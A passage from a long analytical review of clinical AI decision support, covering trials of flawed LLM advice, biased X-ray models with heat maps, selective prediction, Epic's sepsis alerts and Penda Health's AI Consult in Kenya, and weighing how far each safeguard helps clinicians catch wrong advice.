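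Most of the 28-point loss inferred for the flawed cases could come from the absence of correct advice. The same team had earlier run *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 physicians. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, give its result as 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points, which is almost the same as the loss. The match may be a coincidence, because the cases in the two trials may not have been equally hard. Still, the Pakistani trial cannot rule out that the flawed advice left physicians no worse off than having no advice.

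A hospital deciding whether to give its physicians a chatbot needs to know whether wrong advice makes them perform worse than they would unaided. If not, physicians benefit from the chatbot's correct advice and its errors do little harm. Otherwise, the hospital has to weigh the harm from wrong advice against that benefit.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) includes a comparison that distinguishes between doctors following wrong AI advice and making the same mistake independently. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to each one and suggested diagnoses, but the doctor saw them in only 140. When the suggestion was wrong and visible, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations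 (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) when it was wrong and hidden.

Many of the shared mistakes, then, would have happened without the assistant. The adjusted difference was 17 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the visible suggestions may have misled doctors a good deal or not at all. Either way, the catch rate was low, at most 43%.

The assistant helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one in an adjusted 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. In the easiest quarter of cases, however, doctors did 7.7 points worse with it. That analysis was exploratory, but the result is what one would expect where doctors have little to gain from advice and can still be misled by it. One author works at Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

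#### When physicians answer first

Bentegeac and colleagues found much less harm. In their trial, 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, worked on difficult kidney cases. Those in the AI group gave up to three diagnoses, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, and could then revise. Their lists included the right disease in 25.4% of cases before the suggestion and 57.5% after it, compared with 37.2% for physicians without AI. Only one correct answer became incorrect after a wrong suggestion.

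Bentegeac and colleagues report that physicians gave up 1 of 69 initially correct answers (1.5%). The 69 appears to include answers on which GPT-5 was also right, since about a quarter of the AI group's first answers were correct, or roughly 69. The chance that a wrong suggestion would overturn a correct answer was therefore probably higher than 1.5%. The format also protected physicians because they could add a bad suggestion to the list and still keep their own diagnosis, which isn't possible when a physician has to choose one treatment. The Milan radiologists who judged first had to settle on a single category, and they gave up correct judgements more often.

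Physicians lost far more by not taking good suggestions. When their first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected 85 of 178 answers (48%). GPT-5 alone had the right disease on its list in 77.1% of cases, about 20 percentage points more than the physicians who used it. Oddly, the AI group's first answers were 12 percentage points less accurate than those of the group without AI. This may be chance, or physicians may put less effort into their first answer when they know a suggestion is coming, which would weaken the main safeguard in a second-opinion workflow.

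### Whether AI training protects

All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically. Flawed advice still lowered their scores, even though the course had given them practice in the skill the trial tested.

The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the training helped. The trained physicians lost about 28 points on the flawed cases. Untrained physicians might have lost 40, or they might have lost the same. To find out, researchers would have to randomise the training as well as the errors.

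The claim that training works is no better supported. Qazi credits the 27.5-point gain in the earlier trial to AI literacy training, and Bentegeac and colleagues also cite the gain as a sign that preparing users matters. But all 60 physicians in that trial had received the training, and the groups differed in their access to the model. Neither trial measured the effect of the training itself, so a hospital can't use these results to estimate how many more chatbot errors its staff would catch after being trained.

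There is better evidence that clinical training helps. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 15 written breast imaging cases to 20 radiology residents in Ankara. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and the researchers had prepared a correct and an incorrect version of each estimate.

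| Residents | Correct management, correct estimate | Correct management, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Years 4 and 5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

When the patient had cancer, the junior residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Wrong estimates barely affected the senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology. Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the juniors.

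The senior residents were almost unaffected by the wrong estimates, but this probably would not hold in a clinic. The wrong estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the correct ones, and the cases described the imaging findings in words, so nobody had to read an image. A resident who knew what the described findings usually mean could see that the estimate did not fit. The very experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment read real mammograms and were much easier to mislead.

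### Whether fluent writing is to blame

NEJM Clinician uses the phrase "fluency trap" for the risk that physicians accept a chatbot's errors because they sound plausible. People tend to take confident, well-organised prose as a sign of knowledge, and a language model writes that way whether or not it is right. The Pakistani trial could not test this explanation because both groups had ChatGPT's prose and only the errors differed. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

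Clinicians can follow AI advice even when it isn't written in fluent prose. The junior residents in Ankara followed advice that consisted of a percentage and a short interpretation, and the radiologists in the Dratsch experiment followed advice that gave only a category.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, come closer to a test because they varied the text of the advice. They asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 cases, and gave some of them advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The errors in the advice were GPT-4's own. In cases GPT-4 got wrong, radiologists shown a single diagnosis with little or no explanation gave the same wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying text was also wrong. The rate was 30% with step-by-step reasoning,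 and 63% to 80% with a list of five possible diagnoses, each briefly justified.

The step-by-step reasoning was three times as long as the short answer but did not mislead more radiologists, so more prose was not enough to persuade. The list was the most misleading format, perhaps because it resembles the way physicians set out a diagnosis themselves. However, GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, getting 5 cases wrong with the short answer, 7 with the list and 4 with the reasoning. The mistakes in the lists may have been more convincing. A proper test would present the same wrong diagnosis in polished and in plain text.

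### A traffic light for each recommendation

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) next tried changing what physicians see alongside the advice, in a trial described in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Both groups had the same recommendations, but one also received a nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without removing any option. The nudge was a statement of ChatGPT's general accuracy and a coloured confidence signal for each case.

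Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The abstract combines flawed and correct advice in this figure, so it is unclear whether the nudge helped physicians catch more errors. Half of the cases had flawed advice and half had correct advice, so the two effects must add up to about 15 points. If the nudge had no effect on cases with correct advice, it raised scores by about 15 points on cases with flawed advice. If it also made physicians doubt correct advice and lowered their scores on those cases by 5 points, the gain on flawed advice was about 20 points. But the nudge could have produced the same average by reassuring physicians about correct advice, without helping them catch more errors.

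The design also combines the colours with a reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and either one alone might have worked just as well.

#### How the signal works, and when it would mislead

According to the trial's registration, under the same title on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the mean rating determines the signal's colour. The signal is red if the mean is below ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, orange if it is above that level but below 100%, and green only if all three models are 100% confident.

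Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on those datasets is 85%. Ratings of 95, 90 and 55 have a mean of 80, so the physician sees red. Ratings of 98, 97 and 65 have a mean of about 87, so the physician sees orange. The 65 may be the most useful information available, but averaging hides it. The physician would also see orange if all three models gave 99, so the colour doesn't distinguish near-certainty from disagreement between the models.

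The cut-off for red also compares two different quantities, a model's stated confidence and a measured accuracy. If the models habitually state high confidence, many wrong recommendations will not be marked red. And if ChatGPT improved to 95% accuracy while the three models still rated sound recommendations at about 90, most sound recommendations would be marked red, and physicians would either override good advice or learn to ignore the colour.

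Averaging across models helps only if they make different mistakes. All three rate the same written case, so if the physician left out an important symptom, none of the ratings can account for it. The models may also share errors from similar training data, and one of them, GPT-5.1, rates advice from ChatGPT-5.1. When all three agree on a wrong diagnosis, the physician sees a reassuring colour for advice they should doubt.

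The trial probably made the signal look better than it would in practice. Because the researchers inserted the errors, a model rating a recommendation could detect that it differed from the answer the model would have given. ChatGPT's own errors are probably harder to detect this way, because a similar model has already given the wrong diagnosis as its answer. A stronger test would use these errors alongside correct recommendations from ChatGPT and count how many of each received a red signal.

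## Hospital clinicians and a biased diagnostic model

Researchers in the Pakistani trial planted separate errors in individual cases. A model can also be systematically biased, which MedPath's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of a trial registration, defines as making inaccurate predictions for entire subpopulations. Such a model's errors recur in patients who share a characteristic, such as being over 80, rather than occurring at random.

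A diagnostic model can learn doctors' errors from medical records. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the computer scientist Jenna Wiens gives the example of records in which doctors underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on those records could learn to treat being female as a sign of lower risk. A credit model can learn a similar bias against a group of loan applicants.

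Systematic errors are in principle easier to catch than random ones, because a clinician who knows the pattern can discount the advice every time it applies. But the pattern is difficult to learn. Suppose 10% of patients are over 80, and the model is wrong for 40% of them and 5% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is only 8.5%. A clinician who sees 20 of these patients in a month would see about one error among the two patients over 80 and about one among the other 18, and would have little reason to suspect that age mattered.

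### What the biased model did to accuracy

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard (2023) tested whether clinicians notice this kind of bias. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure (a sudden inability to breathe well enough), along with examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. A patient could have more than one.

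Participants diagnosed two patients without AI and then six with it. The AI gave each possible cause a score from 0 to 100. For three of the six patients the scores came from a standard model, and for the other three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. A randomly chosen 226 clinicians also saw a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. The other 231 saw only the scores. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the share of correct diagnoses in each condition:

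| | Scores only | Scores and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. According to Healthcare Dive, the 2.3-point benefit of heat maps with the biased model was not statistically significant.

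Unlike the Pakistani trial, this experiment compared clinicians' aided and unaided scores, and it shows that wrong advice can leave clinicians worse off than no advice. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the 11-point loss. The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness could have lowered the later scores a little, but the same clinicians improved with the standard model after the same two cases.

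A biased model is sometimes right, so the 61.7% does not measure how often clinicians caught its errors. A model that predicts pneumonia for everyone over 80, for example, will be correct about those who have it.

If these gains and losses carried over to practice, a model without heat maps would raise average accuracy as long as its bias affected fewer than about 20% of patients. With heat maps, the threshold would be about 33%. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy could therefore see an improvement and miss that its clinicians had become much less accurate for one group of patients.

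The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that the biased model without heat maps harmed clinicians' diagnoses mainly by lowering specificity, meaning that they diagnosed conditions patients did not have. This fits how the researchers built the bias, at least for pneumonia and heart failure, where the models gave high scores to old or overweight patients. The bias in Wiens's example would instead lead clinicians to miss heart failure in women. The experiment is weaker evidence about that kind of bias, which might be harder to catch because a low score gives the clinician nothing specific to check.

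### A patient over 80 without pneumonia

One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. The researchers made it by training a model to predict age from X-rays and then presenting its output to clinicians as a pneumonia score.

The University of Michigan published a case in which the patient had respiratory failure but not pneumonia. The biased model gave a high pneumonia score, and its heat map highlighted the collarbones, ribs and spine, where low bone density is a sign of age, while leaving the lungs largely unmarked. The standard model's heat map for a patient who did have pneumonia showed a bright patch over one lung.

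To reject the advice, a clinician had to notice that the coloured areas lay outside the lungs, although pneumonia is a lung infection. The clinician then had to conclude that the score was no use for judging this patient's lungs and go back to the X-ray, laboratory results and examination. The clinician didn't need to work out that the bones had indicated the patient's age, though this would have explained the error.

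Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. Pneumonia is common in old age, so the suggestion would have seemed reasonable. Anyone who had seen a few sensible heat maps might also have attributed an odd one to imprecise colouring.

Another biased model attributed respiratory failure to heart failure in overweight patients. Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, told Axios that the model's heat maps highlighted body fat (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023). Excess weight is a risk factor for heart failure, so a clinician could have found a medical reason to accept this score too, although the model had reached it by a shortcut.

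### Why heat maps fail as a safeguard

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had chosen explanations they considered obvious, which showed the model focusing entirely on irrelevant parts of the X-ray. They had expected clinicians to notice and ignore the predictions.

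A heat map shows which parts of an X-ray influenced the model's diagnosis, but not how the model interpreted them. Pneumonia and heart failure, for example, can both cloud the lungs. If a model mistakes one for the other, its heat map will highlight the cloudy area just as it would for a correct diagnosis, and a clinician who has learned to check that the colour is over the lungs will be reassured. Heat maps can therefore expose only some errors, and the experiment tested the ones they should expose best.

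Even an odd location helps only someone who knows what it implies. Clinicians learn how diseases appear on X-rays, but few learn that an image model can be accurate by detecting age, weight or the type of scanner. AuntMinnie reported that two-thirds of the participants did not know that an AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. To someone without that knowledge, bright ribs look like a fault in the picture rather than a reason to discard the score.

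Using the heat map as a real check also takes time, because a clinician has to examine it for every patient, including the large majority for whom the model is right. In an editorial published with the study, Rohan Khera of Yale University and colleagues warn that time pressure would probably make automation bias worse than it was in the study's web survey.

#### When an explanation makes the answer cheap to check

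Defenders of explanations can reply that heat maps are a poor example. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance when it lets clinicians detect a wrong answer faster than they could solve the case from scratch. If a system attributes a patient's breathlessness to heart failure and shows a high level of BNP, a substance that a strained heart releases into the blood, as the reason, the clinician can look up the result in seconds. If the biased pneumonia model had come with a line of text naming age as the main reason for its score, many more clinicians might have rejected it.

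Some of the experiments already described support this. In the Milan mammogram experiment, participants made roughly half as many biased decisions when they saw heat maps. A radiologist can look at the highlighted spot and see whether it contains a suspicious lesion, so the same type of explanation is easier to check for someone who reads images all day. Jabbour and colleagues studied clinicians who treat patients and acknowledged that others might understand the explanations better. Wrong estimates barely affected the senior residents in Ankara, who could also easily check them against the written descriptions of the findings.

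The evidence is still limited because the Milan test was small and the Ankara study did not compare advice with and without explanations. The junior residents in Ankara had the same descriptions as the seniors and still followed many of the wrong estimates, so whether an answer is easy to verify depends on who is verifying it. Researchers have not settled this question for loan evaluators who receive explanations with a recommendation. For now, a hospital has good reason to prefer explanations that cite facts its clinicians can look up, but before relying on them it should test whether they help clinicians catch wrong advice.

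### Withholding the advice that is likely to be wrong

If clinicians cannot reliably recognise bad advice, the system could avoid showing it to them. In selective prediction, a model withholds output that seems unreliable and leaves the decision to the clinician. Similarly, under Agarwal and colleagues' plan for chest X-rays, radiologists would read uncertain cases without the AI's prediction.

Developers have often estimated the benefit by simulation. They collect separate decisions from physicians and a model on the same cases, then calculate how accurate the two would be under different ways of dividing the work. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* uses this method with nine physicians reading X-rays for a severe form of lung injury. The calculation assumes that clinicians who know the AI has withheld its opinion will decide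 exactly as they would if there were no AI.

*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states, again using patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician diagnosed three patients without AI and six with AI scores, and chose treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD. This time the researchers did not bias the model on purpose. It was right in 75% of its 135 predictions, and they picked out 28 on which its average accuracy was 10%.

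One randomly chosen group of 125 clinicians saw every prediction. The other 134 saw the good predictions, but the message "the model defers to you" replaced each of the 28 poor ones. The table covers only the diagnoses and treatments that those 28 predictions applied to.

| | Correct diagnoses | False diagnoses | Missed diagnoses | Correct treatment decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 27% | 39% | 64% |
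| Poor prediction shown | 56% | 43% | 44% | 53% |
| Poor prediction withheld | 64% | 21% | 46% | 58% |

False diagnoses are counted as a share of the assessments in which the condition was absent, and missed diagnoses as a share of those in which it was present.

Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when they saw the poor predictions. They corrected roughly 50% to 60% of them, but they would have done better with no AI. Withholding the predictions recovered eight of the ten points lost for diagnosis but only five of the eleven lost for treatment, which matters more to the patient.

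All of the recovery in diagnosis came from fewer false diagnoses. Clinicians missed slightly more conditions when the system withheld a poor prediction than when it displayed one. Compared with having no AI, withholding predictions was associated with a relative increase of 18% in missed diagnoses and 35% in missed treatments. Only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, so the evidence that withholding makes clinicians undertreat is stronger than the evidence that it makes them miss diagnoses, which is only suggestive.

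Selective prediction still looks worthwhile when judged by overall accuracy. When the model was mostly right, clinicians' accuracy rose from 80% alone to 85% or 86% with its help. Weighting the results by the number of poor and good predictions gives an overall accuracy of about 77% without AI, 79% with every prediction shown and 81% with the poor ones withheld. This rough calculation counts a missed pneumonia and an unnecessary course of antibiotics as equally bad, although in an emergency a missed pneumonia could be far worse.

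#### How a withheld prediction becomes a missed diagnosis

Suppose a patient has both COPD and pneumonia. The model gives COPD a score of 85 and heart failure a score of 20, and defers on pneumonia. COPD is enough to explain the breathlessness, so the clinician prescribes steroids but no antibiotics. This is an omission error, although the message explicitly asked for the clinician's own judgement.

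Jabbour and colleagues offer several explanations. Clinicians may have read the deferral message as a sign that the condition was absent. Everyone in the group had to choose the correct meaning of a deferral from three options before seeing the AI's scores, but a person can answer correctly and still feel reassured by a missing score. Clinicians may also have given more weight to the conditions with visible scores because those came to mind more easily. The example of COPD and pneumonia fits either explanation.

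Finally, they suggest that the message made cases seem harder and pushed clinicians into slower, more analytical thinking, which some research associates with more diagnostic errors. This seems less likely to be the main cause, because average difficulty ratings rose only from 1.17 to 1.27 on a four-point scale.

If the partial display is the cause, the system could withhold all three scores whenever one is unreliable. In an earlier experiment with wildlife photographs, participants saw either the AI's whole answer or nothing, and withholding reduced the harm from wrong advice. But in the hospital study, withholding all three scores would have hidden 41 mostly accurate predictions along with the 28 poor ones. The system could also require the clinician to record a separate judgement on each withheld condition before prescribing. The participants already had to rate all three conditions, though,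 so this requirement alone would probably not be enough.

#### Finding the predictions to withhold

Jabbour and colleagues used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, information a working system would not have. They also hid a few harmless predictions to make their system less than perfect, but it was still far better informed than a real one.

Real systems often withhold advice based on the model's own uncertainty instead. Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition*, tested this approach on intensive care data and found that it could make performance substantially worse. The models were often uncertain about correct predictions and confident about wrong ones, particularly for conditions that were rare in the data. Withholding the uncertain predictions would therefore remove good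 advice and leave bad advice in place. It would probably not filter out the biased pneumonia model's errors either, because that model could be very confident that a patient was over 80.

Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaboration*, studied a different approach, in which a second model, the auditor, suppresses predictions that are likely to be poor. They did so partly because medical models can be less accurate for some groups of patients. An auditor could learn that the first model overdiagnoses pneumonia in people over 80, provided that someone has recorded which of those patients really had it. It would be much less useful against the bias in Wiens's example. If the records wrongly list women with heart failure as healthy, the first model's low scores for them will look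 correct, and an auditor trained on the same records will not suppress those scores.

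## Alerts in working hospitals and clinics

Clinicians in an experiment have little to do except judge the cases in front of them, but those in a working hospital receive warnings between other tasks, and many of the warnings are about patients who turn out to be fine. Researchers have studied two warning systems in daily use. One estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in American hospitals. The other reads clinicians' notes in Kenyan clinics and warns them of possible mistakes.

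### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a medical-records company, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a risk score from the patient's record, and a score above the hospital's threshold triggers an alert. The alert should prompt staff to examine the patient and, if they suspect sepsis, to start antibiotics early.

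Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). At a score threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, which means that it scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without sepsis 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

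The number of useful alerts shrinks quickly:

| | Hospital stays | Flagged stays per case |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 6,971 | |
| Flagged, with sepsis | 843 | 8 |
| Flagged, with sepsis and no timely antibiotics | 183 | 38 |

Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and clinicians had given most of those patients timely antibiotics anyway. Staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert could have sped up.

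Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that the 183 patients count in the model's favour because clinicians might otherwise have missed them. Epic also noted that a hospital that sets the threshold to catch more cases has to accept more work. Both points are fair, and 183 patients in under a year is a lot for one health system. But those patients benefit only if clinicians act on their alerts out of nearly 7,000, and the study used past records, so it couldn't test whether clinicians would.

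Part of the dispute was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, but objects that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

### Why a clinician might reasonably dismiss most alerts

Starting sepsis treatment after every alert would be wrong 88% of the time, compared with 12% for dismissing every alert. The clinician should still check each patient, because missing sepsis is far worse than examining a patient who doesn't have it. At five minutes each, 38 checks take just over three hours. Many hospitals would consider that time well spent, but it leaves less time for other patients, and to the clinician it feels like a long run of checks that find nothing.

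Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after too many false or unimportant ones. It can set in without the clinician noticing any harm. Suppose 12 of 100 alerts are true, and a clinician who glances at each patient's chart dismisses 80 of the false alerts and 4 of the true ones, so 95% of the dismissals are correct. After some months the clinician glances more quickly and dismisses 86 false alerts and 9 true ones. Because 91% of the dismissals are still correct, the clinician sees little change, but the share of true alerts they dismiss has risen from a third to three-quarters. As with a missed cancer, they may never find out, because the patient can deteriorate hours later on someone else's shift.

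The absence of an alert was also almost no evidence that a patient didn't have sepsis. About 5.4% of the unflagged patients at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients. The study can't show how often the lack of an alert led clinicians to make omission errors.

### What the second version changed

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems while the old version ran silently alongside. The 2021 findings therefore don't describe the current model, but they still matter for hospitals using the old one. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used version 2 and that more than 100 organisations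 still used version 1. The University of Michigan itself kept version 1 for live alerts until late 2024, more than three years after the first validation appeared.

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at all four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients version 2 flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1.

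Both studies include Michigan, which allows a rough comparison. In 2021, version 1 caught 33% of sepsis cases there, and 12% of its flags were true. Version 2 caught 60%, and 13% of its flags were true. The studies define sepsis differently, but version 2 seems to miss far fewer patients, with about the same proportion of false alarms.

Clinicians can face more false alerts than these percentages suggest, because one patient can trigger many alerts. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold, only one in 21 to 35 came within 12 hours before the onset of sepsis. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, which reduces interruptions considerably but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

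Alert timing improved in version 2. In the cases it caught, its first alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering antibiotics or a blood culture. Version 1 used antibiotic orders to calculate its score, so a high score could partly reflect what a clinician already suspected. Version 2 still can't give a reliable score without a blood count, and between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases developed in the first hour of a visit, before one was available.

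These figures may somewhat overstate the alerts' accuracy. The 2026 study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Untreated sepsis therefore didn't count as a miss, and an alert that prompted unnecessary treatment could help a patient meet the definition, making the alert look correct. Sepsis rates didn't rise after the switch to version 2, which suggests that the second problem was small.

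A hospital can't simply rely on another hospital's results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83 in earlier validations of version 1 of the model. For version 2, the score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's threshold.

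Neither validation measured how often clinicians dismissed true alerts or whether patients did better. Clinicians have a better reason to respond to alerts from the improved version 2, but the improvement isn't evidence that they do.

### An AI that checks the clinician

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. In Penda's tool, AI Consult, GPT-4o reviews the officer's notes during the visit and warns of possible errors. This reverses the usual roles, because the professional decides first and the AI checks the decision. The AI can also be wrong, so the officer has to judge each warning. An officer who leaves a decision unchanged after a warning has overridden the AI.

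Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who thought an infant had a cold. A yellow warning prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She said she would otherwise have sent him home. The warning worked because it named something she could check in a minute with a stethoscope.

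Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the system works. Each time the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription, the AI reviews everything entered so far. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- Green is a tick, and the officer carries on.
- Yellow is a bell for moderate concerns, which the officer can open or ignore.
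- Red is a pop-up for safety-critical problems. The officer has to acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the decision as it is.

If the officer changes something, the AI reviews the record again and may lower the warning to yellow or green. Penda had to adjust the thresholds before the warnings were usable. In early tests, red warnings appeared too often for missing details in the patient's history, so Penda made that rule more lenient. It also added the green tick because officers had been waiting to see whether a warning was coming.

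#### Errors with and without the tool

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. The study covers almost 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing which officers had the tool. The results below are for the main period, after officers had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates are calculated from the reported reductions.

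| | Reduction in errors | Visits per error avoided | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 | about 35% | about 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 | about 57% | about 49% |

This improvement occurred in routine care and on a large scale, but by the panel's standard, officers with the tool still made a treatment error in about half of their visits.

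The physicians could judge only what the officers had written down, and AI Consult prompts officers to write more. By the end of the study, notes were about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the apparent improvement in diagnosis may therefore be better record-keeping. The physicians also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked there, and the company selected the physicians on the panel. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much this could have skewed the results, but people with less at stake still needed to test the findings.

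#### How often officers ignored the warnings

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. For a baseline, AI Consult also ran during visits with officers who didn't have access to it, without showing them its warnings. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing officers the warnings had made almost no difference. By the end of the study, it had fallen to 20% with the tool and was still 40% without it.

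Part of the fall came from officers making fewer mistakes in the first place. The share of visits that started with a red warning dropped from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool and hardly changed among the others. Officers may have learned what triggers a warning. It is harder to tell whether they had become better clinicians or just better at avoiding AI Consult's warnings, though the lower error ratings suggest that at least some of the drop reflected better care.

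An officer can be right to leave a red warning standing. One officer complained that AI Consult showed red for injections even after the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Overriding that warning was correct, but it counts against the officer just as ignoring a warning about a dangerous prescription would.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, includes a later review of 1,000 red warnings. Kenyan family physicians rated 92% of the warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed 19.5% of the warnings in full and 57.3% in part, and ignored 23.2%.

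Officers ignored 232 warnings outright, and at least 190 of these were not unsafe, since there were only 42 unsafe warnings in total. The trial report doesn't give the number of unsafe warnings that officers followed, so the share they caught is unknown. The physicians considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 484 of these, the officers had followed some or all of the advice. Most likely, they often acted on one part of a sound warning and left out another important part.

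### Whether the advice did harm

Before Penda introduced the colour-coded version, its quality team audited 100 cases from an earlier version that gave advice only on request, and rated none of the advice unsafe. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. If that were the true rate, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be less than one in a thousand. The two reviews must have used different standards, or the tool's advice changed between them. Either way, a small audit by the organisation that built the tool gives a hospital little assurance that it is safe.

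Harmful advice does no damage if the clinician rejects it. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of the reviewed encounters, which would have protected some patients from bad advice and deprived others of good advice.

In the 2025 study, Penda's staff filed 12 reports of patients who were harmed or nearly harmed, and reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice was the cause. But the reports cover only problems that staff noticed. A clinician who accepted a plausible but wrong suggestion might never have known it was wrong, so the reports are weak evidence that wrong advice did no harm.

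The reports are more informative about warnings that had no effect. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the officer saw them, because the pop-ups didn't always appear that early in the rollout. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after the silent version had raised red warnings that nobody could see. In three other cases, the officer had AI Consult but it failed to suggest a safer course. In one of these, a pregnant patient received a drug that is unsafe in the first trimester.

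### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

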